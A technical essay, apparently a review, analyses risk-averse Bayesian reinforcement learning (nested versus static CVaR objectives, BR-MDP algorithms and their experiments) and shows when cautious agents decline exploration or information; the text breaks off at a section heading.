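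Suppose eight equally likely models give returns of 1, 2 and so on up to 8, and the agent has no decisions to make. At a tail fraction of 0.5, the static epistemic value is the average of the worst four returns, 2.5. The nested value is also 2.5 if the agent learns the true model in one step. If the agent instead receives three signals, each halving the set of remaining models, the risk measure keeps only the worse half at each step, and the nested value is 1, the worst return. The returns and initial beliefs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the number of steps.

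The nested objective also adds up the penalties for separate unknowns. For example, suppose a route has 16 stretches whose average travel times have independent normal posteriors, each with a standard deviation of one minute. At a tail fraction of 0.5, the nested objective deducts about 0.8 minutes for each stretch, or 12.8 in total. The static epistemic objective deducts only 3.2 minutes, because it depends on the uncertainty in the total travel time. Errors on different stretches partly cancel in that total, so its standard deviation is only 4 minutes.

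A tail fraction therefore means something different in a nested objective. In the dual form, a tail fraction of $\alpha$ lets an adversary multiply the probability of an outcome by up to $1/\alpha$ at every step. Lin and colleagues use a tail fraction of 0.6 over six steps in their main experiments, which allows a factor of up to $(1/0.6)^6$, or about 21, for a whole history. A static CVaR with the same limit would have a tail fraction of about 0.05. The adversary in the nested objective often cannot reach this limit, because it can change the weights of the models but not the randomness within them.

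### Neither value is always lower

The nested objective is not always more cautious than the static one, although the examples so far suggest that it is. Lin and colleagues offer a short derivation of that claim for CVaR. In terms of rewards, their inequality means that the nested value can never exceed the static one, but their next sentence states the opposite, that the static objective always has the higher cost. Two examples, which are new calculations and not results from the paper, show that neither statement is true in general.

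In the first problem, which has four models, the best static value is 5 and the best nested value is 3, so the nested objective is more conservative.

For the second, suppose that two models are equally likely and that the expected reward is 10 under model 1 and 0 under model 2. Before the reward arrives, the agent sees a signal that indicates the true model with probability 0.8. The agent has no decisions to make, and the tail fraction is 0.5. The static value is 0 because model 2 is the worse half of the models.

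The nested value is calculated backward, starting after the signal. If the signal indicates model 1, the posterior gives that model a probability of 0.8. The worst half of the cases consists of a reward of 0 with probability 0.2 and a reward of 10 with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is 6. If the signal indicates model 2, the CVaR is 0. Under model 2, the signal wrongly indicates model 1 with probability 0.2, so the value at the start is $0.2\times 6=1.2$. Under model 1, the signal is correct with probability 0.8, so the value is 4.8. The worse half is again model 2, so the nested value is 1.2.

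| Value assigned after the signal | Average under model 1 | Average under model 2 | CVaR at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own expected reward (static) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the posterior | 6.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| CVaR over the posterior (nested) | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The middle row shows where the derivation goes wrong. Lin and colleagues replace the later CVaR with an average over the posterior. CVaR is never above the mean, so this step cannot lower the value, and here it raises it from 1.2 to 3.2. They then equate the result with the static value, citing the rule that an average of conditional averages is the overall average. The rule would apply if the averages after the signal used the same model as the first step. But the posterior average mixes both models, so after a misleading signal under model 2 it is still 8, while the true expected reward is 0.

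The fresh draw causes this optimism. At the first step the risk measure concentrates on model 2, but after a misleading signal it is applied again to a posterior that favours model 1. If a guaranteed reward of 1 were available before the signal, an agent maximising the nested objective would decline it for a prospect whose expected return is zero in half of the models. A nested value is therefore not a lower bound on the expected return in the worst fraction of models, and anyone who wants such a bound should use the static epistemic objective.

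### Computing a policy

Even with a few candidate models, the posterior can take infinitely many values, so a table of $V_t(s,\mu)$ is impossible without rounding. Lin and colleagues borrow an idea from partially observable MDPs. The best value in such a problem is the maximum of a set of functions averaged over the belief about the hidden part. The literature calls them alpha-functions, a name that has nothing to do with the tail fraction. Here the hidden part is the model, and

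$$V_t(s,\mu)=\max_{A\in\Gamma_t}\sum_m \mu(m)\,A(s,m).$$

For CVaR, the threshold form gives the function for an action $a$ and a threshold $u$:

$$A(s,m)=u-\frac1\alpha\max\Big(u-\mathbb{E}\big[r_t(s,a,\xi)+V_{t+1}(s',\mu')\,\big|\,m\big],\,0\Big).$$

In a risk-neutral problem, the value function is piecewise linear in the belief. The shortfall term removes this property, so exact methods for partially observable MDPs do not apply.

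The set of functions also grows very fast. Each function in $\Gamma_t$ combines an action with a function from $\Gamma_{t+1}$ for every possible outcome, so if $\Gamma_{t+1}$ contains $k$ functions, $\Gamma_t$ has $|\mathcal{A}|\,k^{|\Xi|}$ candidates, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $|\Xi|$ the number of outcomes. With five possible bets and two outcomes, there are 5 candidates in the last round, 125 with two rounds left, 78,125 with three and about 30 billion with four. Each candidate also needs a threshold.

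The approximation of Lin and colleagues keeps one function per action:

$$\tilde A_t(s,m)=u_t-\frac1\alpha\max\Big(u_t-\mathbb{E}[r_t|m]-\max_{\tilde A_{t+1}}\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde A_{t+1}(s',m)\,\big|\,m\big],\,0\Big).$$

For each model, the approximation now averages over outcomes before taking the inner maximum. The next action can therefore depend on the true model, which the agent will not know, but not on the latest outcome, which the agent will have seen. Using the true model raises the value, and ignoring the latest outcome lowers it.

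The algorithm starts with one threshold for each step and repeats three operations:

1. Work backwards from the last step, computing $\tilde A_t$ for every action, state and model.
2. Average the functions for the first step over the current posterior, and take the action with the highest result.
3. Move all the thresholds a little in the direction that raises this value.

For the first threshold, the slope is $1 - p/\alpha$, where $p$ is the posterior probability of the models below the threshold. The slope is zero when $p$ equals the tail fraction $\alpha$. Lin and colleagues ran 100 rounds of this search with shrinking steps. They prove that every local optimum is global if the costs and the state rule are convex. During execution, the agent still updates its posterior after each outcome and picks the action whose function has the highest average under the new posterior.

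They also claim that the approximate value, after the search over thresholds, never exceeds the true optimum, but a small example contradicts this. A coin lands heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, both equally likely. The agent watches one toss, then earns 10 if it guesses the next one correctly. At a tail fraction of 0.5, its best strategy is to guess the side it saw, which gives a nested value of 4.4. The approximation gives 6 because it picks the better guess separately for each model, as though the agent knew the bias.

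In the betting problem described below, the approximation did underestimate the exact values, by 0 to 33 per cent across eleven priors. Lin and colleagues call the difference small, which is fair for about half of the priors.

### Betting and inventory experiments

The gambler in the first experiment plays six rounds and can bet 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 in each. A win pays twice the stake and a loss costs the stake, so betting is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above one third. The candidate values for this chance are 0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9, with a uniform prior over them. In each of 100 replications, every method computed a policy from the same 5, 10 or 100 past outcomes, and the policy was scored in the true environment.

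Two of the other methods never update their estimates. The maximum-likelihood policy treats the win rate in the data as the true one. The distributionally robust policy samples models from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. The table gives the mean return, with the variance between replications in brackets. Each row covers one combination of true win probability and number of past outcomes.

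| Win probability | Past outcomes | BR-MDP, exact, 0.6 | BR-MDP, approximate, 0.6 | Maximum likelihood | BR-MDP, worst case | Distributionally robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5 | 7.83 (14.67) | 7.21 (15.44) | 5.88 (54.12) | 2.12 (6.66) | 0.10 (1.09) |
| 0.45 | 10 | 8.82 (9.92) | 8.26 (11.42) | 6.30 (26.46) | 2.38 (7.02) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| 0.45 | 100 | 9.26 (7.51) | 9.13 (7.73) | 9.45 (9.92) | 1.15 (3.42) | 0.00 (0.00) |
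| 0.55 | 5 | 16.27 (15.05) | 16.12 (15.52) | 15.85 (46.92) | 3.65 (8.35) | 0.12 (1.31) |
| 0.55 | 10 | 17.83 (8.24) | 17.16 (6.50) | 17.95 (34.22) | 4.25 (4.49) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| 0.55 | 100 | 18.12 (5.90) | 17.89 (6.20) | 18.25 (6.92) | 1.36 (2.46) | 0.00 (0.00) |

Always betting 5 has an expected return of 10.5 when the true probability is 0.45. Lin and colleagues report that, with ten data points, the maximum-likelihood gambler refused to bet in 40 of the 100 replications. If the other 60 each score 10.5, the mean is 6.30 and the variance 26.46, exactly as in the table. So the variance reflects how much a policy depends on the data set it came from, not luck in the betting. The table's variance of 54.12 for five data points does not fit this reading, because scores between 0 and 10.5 cannot have a variance much above 27.6.

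With 5 or 10 data points, the BR-MDP policies depended much less on the data than the maximum-likelihood policy did. With 100 points, the maximum-likelihood policy had a slightly higher mean in both environments.

It is less clear that risk aversion produced the improvement. Three wins in ten give a maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.3, which is below the break-even point, so the gambler who relies on that estimate never bets. A risk-neutral Bayesian with the same data and the uniform prior has a posterior mean of 0.36 and bets at once. The BR-MDP gambler, who averages over the worst 60 per cent of the posterior, uses a figure of 0.28 and waits for better results. Lin and colleagues observed this pattern in the 40 replications, where the BR-MDP gambler did not bet at first but started later. They credit time consistency, but any agent that updates its posterior can change its decision in this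 way. The experiment lacked a necessary control, a risk-neutral Bayes-adaptive agent.

The gambler also sees the outcome of every round, even after betting nothing, so the experiment cannot show whether a nested objective would discourage an agent from giving up reward to gain information.

The positive returns reported for the worst-case BR-MDP are also doubtful. Each of the six candidate win probabilities allows both wins and losses, so Bayes' rule never rules any of them out. An exact worst-case agent would therefore always plan for a win probability of 0.1 and never bet. The positive returns probably come from rounding, since the "exact" method stores the posterior on a grid with steps of 0.1, or from running the method at a risk level just short of the worst case. Lin and colleagues cite the gap between the worst-case BR-MDP agent and the distributionally robust one as evidence for the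 nested objective, but the two would perform the same if the calculation were exact.

The second experiment concerns a warehouse with room for 15 units, run over six periods. Demand follows a Poisson distribution with a true mean of 12. Holding a unit costs 4 and failing to supply one costs 6. Every method had ten past observations of demand. The times are the average number of seconds needed to compute a policy.

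| Policy | Mean return, inventory | Variance, inventory | Time, inventory | Time, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR-MDP, exact, 0.6 | −81.63 | 5.15 | 2,951.12 | 65.52 |
| BR-MDP, approximate, 0.6 | −83.55 | 12.82 | 224.57 | 5.02 |
| Maximum likelihood | −84.44 | 54.17 | 2.58 | 0.74 |
| BR-MDP, worst case | −83.25 | 3.46 | 2,947.20 | 67.83 |
| Distributionally robust | −99.77 | 0.00 | 2.44 | 0.69 |

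The exact BR-MDP policy's mean return was about 3 per cent higher than the maximum-likelihood policy's, and its variance was a tenth as large. The approximation was about 13 times faster than the exact method on both problems, but it lost about two thirds of the gain in mean return. As in the betting game, the agent observes the full demand however much it orders, whereas a real shop that runs out of stock can often observe only its sales.

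### A method for infinite horizons

The approximation works only for a fixed number of steps, and it uses a single threshold per step even though the best threshold depends on the state and the posterior. *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin and Zhou, 2023) addresses both problems. With a discount factor $\gamma<1$, applying the Bellman equation shrinks any error in the values by a factor of $\gamma$ each time, so there is one optimal value function. Using the same policy at every step, based on the state and posterior, achieves it.

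To find this function, they look for the lowest values that satisfy, for every state, posterior and action,

$$V(s,\mu)\ \ge\ \rho_{m\sim\mu}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,\xi)+\gamma V(s',\mu')\,\big|\,m\big]\Big).$$

With the mean in place of $\rho$, this is a linear program, which fast solvers can handle. With CVaR, the right-hand side is a concave function of the values, so the allowed set is not convex and each constraint is a difference of two convex functions. A standard procedure replaces the curved part with a linear approximation at the current solution, solves the easier problem and repeats. "Bilevel" refers to the separate threshold that must be optimised for each combination of state, posterior and action.

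Each posterior has its own constraint, so there are infinitely many constraints. Lin and Zhou assume a finite set of models and begin by storing the prior and, for each model, the posterior that gives that model a probability of 1. The algorithm sets the value at any other reachable posterior to a weighted average of the values at the stored ones. After each solution, it adds the reachable posteriors farthest from the stored set. It stops when the approximate optimal value, which Lin and Zhou present as an upper bound, is close enough to the value of the policy it has found, which they present as a lower bound.

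The upper bound relies on the value function being convex in the posterior, which would ensure that interpolation never gives too low a value. The proof does not account for the updated posterior $\mu'$ changing with $\mu$, and convexity can fail. In the example with the 80 per cent signal, starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5 for model 1 give nested values of 0, 0.73 and 1.2. Interpolating between the outer two gives 0.6 at the midpoint, below the true value of 0.73. A denser set of posteriors makes such errors smaller, but a small gap below the computed upper bound does not prove that the policy is nearly optimal.

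Lin and Zhou tested the method on a car crossing a ten-by-ten road grid, and repeated the test with 200 independent data sets of ten points each. In the table, the worst fifth and worst twentieth refer to these 200 repetitions.

| Policy | Mean return | Worst fifth | Worst twentieth | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR-MDP, mean | −70.06 | −82.06 | −85.72 | 969 |
| BR-MDP, CVaR at 0.2 | −66.02 | −75.50 | −79.97 | 2,546 |
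| BR-MDP, CVaR at 0.05 | −67.51 | −73.72 | −75.67 | 2,639 |
| Distributionally robust | −79.43 | −80.60 | −81.64 | 62 |
| Maximum likelihood | −82.59 | −92.46 | −94.10 | 61 |

This experiment includes a control that the betting game lacked, an agent that updates its beliefs but takes the mean over models. That agent did far better than the maximum-likelihood policy. CVaR at 0.05 improved the worst twentieth of results by another 10 points, so caution evidently helped in addition to learning.

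The cautious agents also had better means, although the Bayes-optimal policy maximises the mean averaged over environments drawn from the agent's beliefs. All 200 replications used the same true environment, and a different one might have favoured the risk-neutral agent. With 1,000 data points, the risk-neutral agent had the best mean, −64.15 against about −65.2 for the two cautious agents, and the three agents' worst twentieths differed by at most 0.2 points.

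### Holding the posterior fixed

Wang and Zhou (2023), in *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations*, simplify the infinite-horizon problem much further by removing the posterior from the state. Each state and action has its own Dirichlet posterior $\phi_{s,a}$ over transition probabilities, computed from past data, and the Bellman equation keeps it fixed at every future step:

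$$V(s)=\max_a\ \rho_{p\sim\phi_{s,a}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]\Big).$$

A table with one value per ordinary state is now enough, and ordinary value iteration finds the solution. This simplification ignores how future observations would change the agent's beliefs. In the two-round bet that introduced the BAMDP, an agent with a fixed posterior expects to lose 1.5 on a bet in round two whatever happens in round one. It therefore passes twice and earns 0, whereas the Bayes-adaptive agent earns 0.5 on average. The fixed-posterior agent passes up this gain even at a tail fraction of 1, so risk aversion is not the cause.

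A fixed posterior can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose two models are equally likely. One gives a reward of 10 at the first step and 0 at the second, and the other gives 0 and then 10. Without discounting, the return is 10 either way. The full BR-MDP gives the correct value of 10, because the first reward reveals which model is true. With a fixed posterior and a tail fraction of 0.5, the agent values each step at 0, as if the true model could change between steps.

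Because a one-time estimate ignores later data, Wang and Zhou's algorithm learns from batches of observations generated by a policy that the agent does not control. After each batch, it updates the posteriors and runs several rounds of Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action in every state. To estimate CVaR for one state and action, it samples transition probabilities from the posterior, computes the expected value under each sample and averages the lowest of these values. It increases the number of samples when a batch contains no new data on that pair and reduces it otherwise.

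The estimates converge to the true optimal values if every state and action appears infinitely often in the data. Where data stop arriving, the posterior keeps some spread and the policy stays cautious. The agent still plans each time as if the current posterior were final. Wang and Zhou cite time consistency as an advantage of the nested form, but it holds here only while the posterior stays the same. When a new batch arrives, the best policy can change in a way the earlier plan did not allow for, so the agent resembles the naive one that replans at every step.

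They also bound the difference between the risk-averse value and the true one, and the bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations. This shows that the risk-averse value converges to the true one, but the bound is too loose to use. With ten states, a tail fraction of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, it needs about 354,000 observations of every relevant state and action to hold with 90 per cent probability. Even then, it limits the error only to 500 times the largest reward, although no two values can differ by more than 20 times that reward.

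For a fixed policy and a large data set, Wang and Zhou's 2025 paper shows that the risk-averse value lies below the true value by an average amount proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of observations. Four times as much data therefore halves the average gap. The gap also grows with the horizon, because the risk measure lowers the value at every future step. If all states are equally uncertain, the total gap is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the reduction for one step, or ten times at a discount factor of 0.9.

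In the 2023 experiments, agents managed an inventory and guessed whether the next toss of ten coins would show more heads than the last. The risk-averse Bayesian agents had lower average values than a risk-neutral one, but their results varied less. As data accumulated, they also had higher average values and less variable results than two distributionally robust methods, though those methods kept their original sets of models while the Bayesian agents updated theirs. A test on a fixed data set was fairer. When true demand was lower than the data indicated, the risk-averse policies did better than the risk-neutral one and worse than the robust ones. At other levels of demand, they did better than the robust ones.

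## Why a risk-averse agent may refuse to explore

The cautious agents in Wang and Zhou's experiments learned from data that another policy collected. An agent that collects its own data controls how much it learns, and a risk measure can lead it to leave its uncertainty unresolved. It may refuse to explore because testing would reduce its reward, because its planner does not account for learning, or because the information itself would lower the value of its best plan.

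### Good's theorem

An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free information before it acts. I. J. Good proved this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, notes that an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey anticipated the result, and finds another forerunner in a 1931 article by Hosiasson. The proof compares two sums, where $u$ is the utility, $a$ an action and $o$ a possible observation:

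$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u\,|\,a,o]\ \ \ge\ \ \max_a \sum_o P(o)\,\mathbb{E}[u\,|\,a,o].$$

The agent chooses an action after each observation on the left side, and chooses one action in advance on the right. The left side cannot be smaller, because the agent could still choose the same action whatever it observes. It is larger only if some observation would change what the agent does.

The proof of Good's theorem assumes that the observation is free and that making it does not affect anything else the outcome depends on. It also assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility, both now and later. A blog post, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and goes through the proof's assumptions.

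Risk aversion is compatible with all of these assumptions. The entropic measure of the total return ranks plans by an expected exponential utility, so an agent that uses it never turns down free information. In reinforcement learning, the assumptions can fail for other reasons. Trying an unfamiliar action usually sacrifices some reward, so the observation isn't free. A planner that holds its posterior fixed ignores how the observation would change its beliefs. And CVaR isn't the expectation of any fixed utility function.

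### When a test costs one round

Suppose an agent has $n$ rounds left and pulls one of two levers, or "arms", in each. The safe arm gives a reward of $s$ per round, with $s$ between 0 and 1. The unknown arm gives either 1 in every round or 0 in every round, so one pull reveals which. The agent assigns probability $b$ to the bad case, where the reward is 0. It maximises the CVaR of its total return at tail fraction $\alpha$. Each model fixes the return of any plan, so the epistemic and pooled objectives agree here.

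An agent that never tries the unknown arm collects $ns$. If it tries the arm in the first round and the arm is good, it keeps pulling it and collects $n$. If the arm is bad, it switches to the safe arm after one round without reward and collects $(n-1)s$. Waiting doesn't help, because a later test forfeits the same reward if the arm is bad and leaves fewer rounds in which to use the result.

When $\alpha \le b$, the arm is bad in all of the worst cases that CVaR averages over. The CVaR of trying the arm is then $(n-1)s$, which is $s$ less than the value of not trying it, so the agent refuses however large $n$ is.

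When $\alpha > b$, the tail contains the whole of the bad case and a share $\alpha-b$ of the good one. Trying is at least as good as refusing if

$$\frac{b\,(n-1)s+(\alpha-b)\,n}{\alpha}\ \ge\ ns .$$

Multiplying by $\alpha$ and collecting the terms in $n$ gives $n(\alpha-b)(1-s) \ge bs$, so the agent breaks even at

$$n=\frac{bs}{(\alpha-b)(1-s)} .$$

With $b=s=0.5$, the break-even points are:

| Tail fraction | Rounds needed to break even |
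|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 10 |
| 0.51 | 50 |
| 0.5 or less | Never |

In the last row, with 1,000 rounds left and a tail fraction of 0.5, the agent takes the safe 500. Trying the arm would have given it either 499.5 or 1,000, with a mean of 749.75. It forgoes about 250 on average to avoid a possible loss of half a unit. A smaller possible loss would not change its decision, because any loss lowers the average of the worst half of outcomes, and that half contains none of the gain. The agent will not change its decision later either, because it learns nothing from the safe arm.

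This does not contradict Good's theorem, because the agent must give up a round's reward to observe the arm. At a tail fraction of 0.6, a free report of the arm's true value would raise the CVaR by $n/12$. Learning the value by pulling the arm gives up 5/12 in CVaR, so the gain and loss are equal at five rounds. At a tail fraction of 0.5 or less, the report would not raise the CVaR, so the agent would accept it only if it were free.

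Nor is the refusal peculiar to CVaR. An agent with the entropic measure tries the arm if

$$b\,e^{\beta s}+(1-b)\,e^{-\beta n(1-s)}\ \le\ 1 .$$

The second term vanishes as $n$ grows, but the first doesn't depend on $n$. With $b=s=0.5$, an agent that maximises expected utility therefore refuses at every horizon if $\beta$ is above about 1.39. At $\beta=1$, it tries the arm when at least three rounds remain. Exponential utility has an upper limit, so if the agent is risk-averse enough, even an unlimited gain cannot compensate for the risk of losing one round's reward.

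The betting game of Rigter and colleagues has a similar threshold. Under its prior, the first bet loses with probability 1/11, or about 9 per cent. At a tail fraction of 0.03, the worst cases can all be episodes that started with a loss, and the agent hardly bets. At 0.2, at least half of the tail must be episodes that started with a win, and RA-BAMCP bets and finishes with 46.84 on average instead of 10. The game is a looser version of the two-arm problem because its prior spreads out most of the probability it gives to winning chances below one half, with only about 1 per cent on chances under 0.1. Betting also earns money at once, so the scores don't separate the return lost by missing information from the return lost by declining good bets.

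### A planner that expects to learn nothing

The last calculation accounted for the agent's option to drop the unknown arm after one bad pull. The simplified BR-MDP cannot, because its Bellman equation keeps the same posterior at every future step. At a tail fraction of 0.6, the bad case makes up five sixths of the tail, so the unknown arm's value is $0.1/0.6 = 0.167$ per round. The safe arm pays 0.5, so the agent refuses to explore at every horizon. This valuation would be correct if the agent had to commit to the unknown arm permanently.

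In general, a fixed-posterior agent tries the arm only if $\alpha(1-s) \ge b$. The Bayes-adaptive agent applies the same condition in its last round, when it can no longer use what it learns. Taking the mean doesn't solve the problem, as the two-round bet showed.

Risk aversion makes matters worse, because the agent then also marks down the actions it knows least about. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, make this explicit for a BR-MDP that uses value at risk. They split the agent's estimate for an action into the correct estimate, given the values of the states that follow, plus an adjustment:

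$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[V(s')]+\gamma\Big(\text{VaR}_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_m[V(s')]\big)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[V(s')]\Big).$$

Here $s$ is again a state, and the value at risk is a quantile of the expected next value across the posterior. When the posterior is continuous, the agent believes the adjustment is negative with probability $1-\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.2$ it is a penalty with probability 0.8. The penalty is largest for the actions with the widest posteriors, to which many exploration methods add a bonus.

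Song and colleagues prove that the average adjustment shrinks as data accumulate, as it does with CVaR. But an agent gathers no data on an action it avoids. In the repeated bet, the posteriors after one win and after seven wins and three losses have the same mean, but their 20 per cent quantiles are 0.45 and 0.55. If a safe option is worth 0.5, an agent that values the bet at this quantile takes it after ten observations but not after one. After one observation, the agent needs more results to become confident, and it won't see them unless something other than its own policy supplies them.

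In Wang and Zhou's Q-learning method, a separate policy gathers the data. Song and colleagues object that this policy is chosen for exploration and takes no account of robustness. The risk aversion then applies only to the policy that the program computes, and the actions taken in the real environment are as risky as the data-gathering policy makes them.

### Paying not to know

Information can also harm an agent that plans for it and gives up no reward to get it. In the four-model problem, the agent sees whether the true model is a G or a B before choosing between a gamble and a sure 3. The choice affects the outcome only under B. The agent uses a tail fraction of 0.5 and foresees that it will apply the same fraction again to the remaining uncertainty.

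| What it learns before choosing | G1 | G2 | B1 | B2 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| The letter | 12 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The letter and the number | 12 | 12 | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |

An agent that must choose without seeing the signal gambles, which it values at 5. It knows beforehand that if it sees the letter B, it will want the sure 3 instead, so it would give up as much as 2 in value to avoid looking. Neither a precommitted agent nor a naive one would give up anything, because the precommitted agent can look and still gamble, and the naive agent doesn't foresee its change of mind.

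Wakker (1988) argued in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that cases like this are unavoidable for anyone who departs from expected utility. The argument relies on the independence condition, which requires that if you prefer one lottery to another, you also prefer it when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. The CVaR agent violates this condition because it prefers the sure 3 to the gamble when those are the only possibilities, but prefers the gamble when each comes with an equal chance of 12.

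Suppose such an agent can learn the result of the mixing event, here the letter, before it chooses. If it learns the result, it will take the sure 3 whenever the choice arises, so accepting the information amounts to choosing the mixture with the sure 3. But it prefers the mixture with the gamble, which it can choose by declining the information. Wakker shows that any violation of independence creates a choice of this form, so, given his other conditions, only an expected-utility maximiser will always accept free information.

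One objection is that the argument tacitly assumes time consistency, which is roughly equivalent to independence, so the argument would be circular. Wakker answers that it assumes only that the agent will do what it prefers when the time comes and can foresee this. The agent may disagree in advance with its later choice but cannot commit to a different one. Schlee (1991), in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, reports that Mark Machina attacked another assumption, that the agent disregards outcomes that can no longer occur. If those outcomes may still influence its choice, the agent can violate independence without ever refusing information. The precommitted CVaR agent is an example, since it gambles after B because of a threshold it chose when G was still possible.

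Schlee keeps Wakker's assumption and considers perfect information, which removes all uncertainty. He proves that perfect information never has negative value if and only if the agent satisfies a dominance condition: if one option does at least as well as another in every case, the agent values it at least as much. CVaR satisfies this condition because it is monotone, and learning both the letter and the number raises the value from 5 to 6.5. Once no uncertainty remains, applying the risk measure again can't change the agent's choice.

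An agent that values a prospect at its mean minus its variance fails the condition. Suppose it can choose between a sure 3 and an option that yields 3 or 10 with equal probability. The second option is never worse, but the agent values it at $6.5-12.25=-5.75$ and takes the sure 3. If it learned the outcome before choosing, it would take the 10 whenever that was available. Learning the outcome first therefore gives it an equal chance of 3 or 10, which it values at $-5.75$. The agent would give up as much as $3-(-5.75)=8.75$ to avoid complete information.

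Suppose that the letter alone identifies the model and that the number is a fair coin toss within that model. Under the pooled objective, learning the true model with certainty still lowers the value from 5 to 3. Under the epistemic objective, learning it does no harm, because the agent compares expected returns within model B and gambles with or without the signal.

In the earlier example with a coin toss and option M, the exponential epistemic objective of Eriksson and Dimitrakakis is 5 if the agent chooses M in advance and 4.2 if it switches to the sure 4 after heads. A sophisticated agent would therefore sacrifice up to 0.8 in reward to avoid seeing the coin before choosing, even though the toss carries no information about the models.

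Nested objectives assign value to information that the agent cannot use. With eight equally likely returns, the nested value was 1 when three successive signals narrowed them down and 2.5 when the return was revealed at once. An agent with no decisions to make would give up as much as 1.5 units of return to skip the intermediate signals. In the example with a signal that was right 80 per cent of the time, the nested value was 1.2 with the signal and 0 without it, so the agent would give up some return to receive a signal it cannot use. An agent that maximises a nested value may therefore avoid or seek observations for reasons unrelated to improving its decisions.

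Philosophers and statisticians have found the same behaviour in agents that hold a set of probability distributions instead of one. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, discuss agents that would pay to avoid data, including one that judges each option by its lowest expected value over such a set. The dual form of CVaR is such a rule. Bradley and Steele (2015) show that Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing decision rules, and that the outcome depends on how the agent handles a sequence of decisions.

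### When caution raises the value of information

In the two-arm problem, the familiar option had a certain payoff, so only exploring carried risk. Risk aversion can instead encourage exploration when the agent would otherwise rely on the uncertain option.

Suppose the agent has ten rounds left and must commit to one arm for all of them. The unknown arm is again equally likely to be good or bad, and returns 10 in total if good and 0 if bad. The safe arm yields 0.3 per round, or 3 in total. A risk-neutral agent takes the unknown arm, for an expected return of 5. If a truthful report first told the agent which case held, it could switch to the safe arm in the bad case, for an expected return of 6.5, so the report is worth 1.5.

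At a tail fraction of 0.8, the unknown arm has a CVaR of 3.75, so the agent still prefers it to the safe return of 3. The report raises the CVaR to 5.625, which makes the report worth almost 1.9 to the agent. The cautious agent values the report more than a risk-neutral agent would because it replaces a return of 0 with one of 3, and this improvement falls entirely within the tail.

The same agent is less willing to explore by pulling the unknown arm. If it can switch arms freely, the highest safe payment at which it would still try the unknown arm is $n(\alpha-b)/\big(b+n(\alpha-b)\big)$, from the break-even formula. The table lists this payment next to the value of the report.

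| Tail fraction | Highest safe payment at which it tries the arm | Most it would pay for the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 1.9 |
| 0.71 | 0.81 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is a finite-horizon version of the Gittins index, the guaranteed payment that an agent would value as much as an uncertain arm. For independent arms and discounted rewards, pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal. *Gittins’ theorem under uncertainty* (2019) points out that the classical proofs all assume an agent that maximises expected value, and so has no aversion to risk or uncertainty.

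Anderson (2012) derives the same pair of effects for ambiguity-averse people. Their indexes are lower than is optimal, as if they undervalued information, but they pay more than ambiguity-neutral people to be told an arm's true mean. In a laboratory test on six two-armed bandits, subjects had indexes significantly below the optimum and paid significantly more than the optimum for information.

Neither effect alone would single out ambiguity aversion, since impatience, for instance, can also lower an index. The two together are stronger evidence because ambiguity aversion predicts both errors, which go in opposite directions. *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Anderson, 2001), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that hyperbolic discounting, ordinary risk aversion and random error do not fit the results. It also reports that the errors varied with the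 number of rounds but not with small changes in the means and variances, although ambiguity aversion predicts that such changes should affect them. Anderson suggests that mental shortcuts in solving a hard planning problem were partly responsible.

He (2025), in *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks*, develops the case of an uncertain familiar option as a theory of search. Someone has a current option, such as a job, whose value to them is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its mean is higher by $\Delta$ than that of the alternative. Examining the alternative also reveals how good the current option is, because people judge by comparison. For a risk-neutral person, and leaving aside any uncertainty about the alternative, this is worth

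$$\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)-\Delta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. With $\Delta=1$ and $\sigma=2$, it comes to about 0.4. The paper's third proposition states that exponential utility makes the value higher, because the person can leave if the current option turns out badly, and that the increase grows with risk aversion.

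The table supports the first part of the proposition but not the second. The value of the report rises with caution only while the agent would otherwise choose the uncertain arm. Below a tail fraction of about 0.71, the agent would take the safe arm anyway, so the report can't help it avoid a loss and can only reveal a gain it no longer relies on. Under the entropic measure, the value likewise rises from 1.5 for a risk-neutral agent to 2.1 at $\beta=0.1$, then falls to 0.7 at $\beta=1$. The second part would be true if the person had to explore the alternative before taking it, but the paper's model allows taking it without exploring first.

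A cautious driver on a road that may be flooded has more reason than a bold one to check the forecast, but won't necessarily explore more. In Anderson's theory and in the two-arm problem, caution increases an agent's demand for outside information but makes the agent less willing to learn by experiment.

### Experiments with free observations

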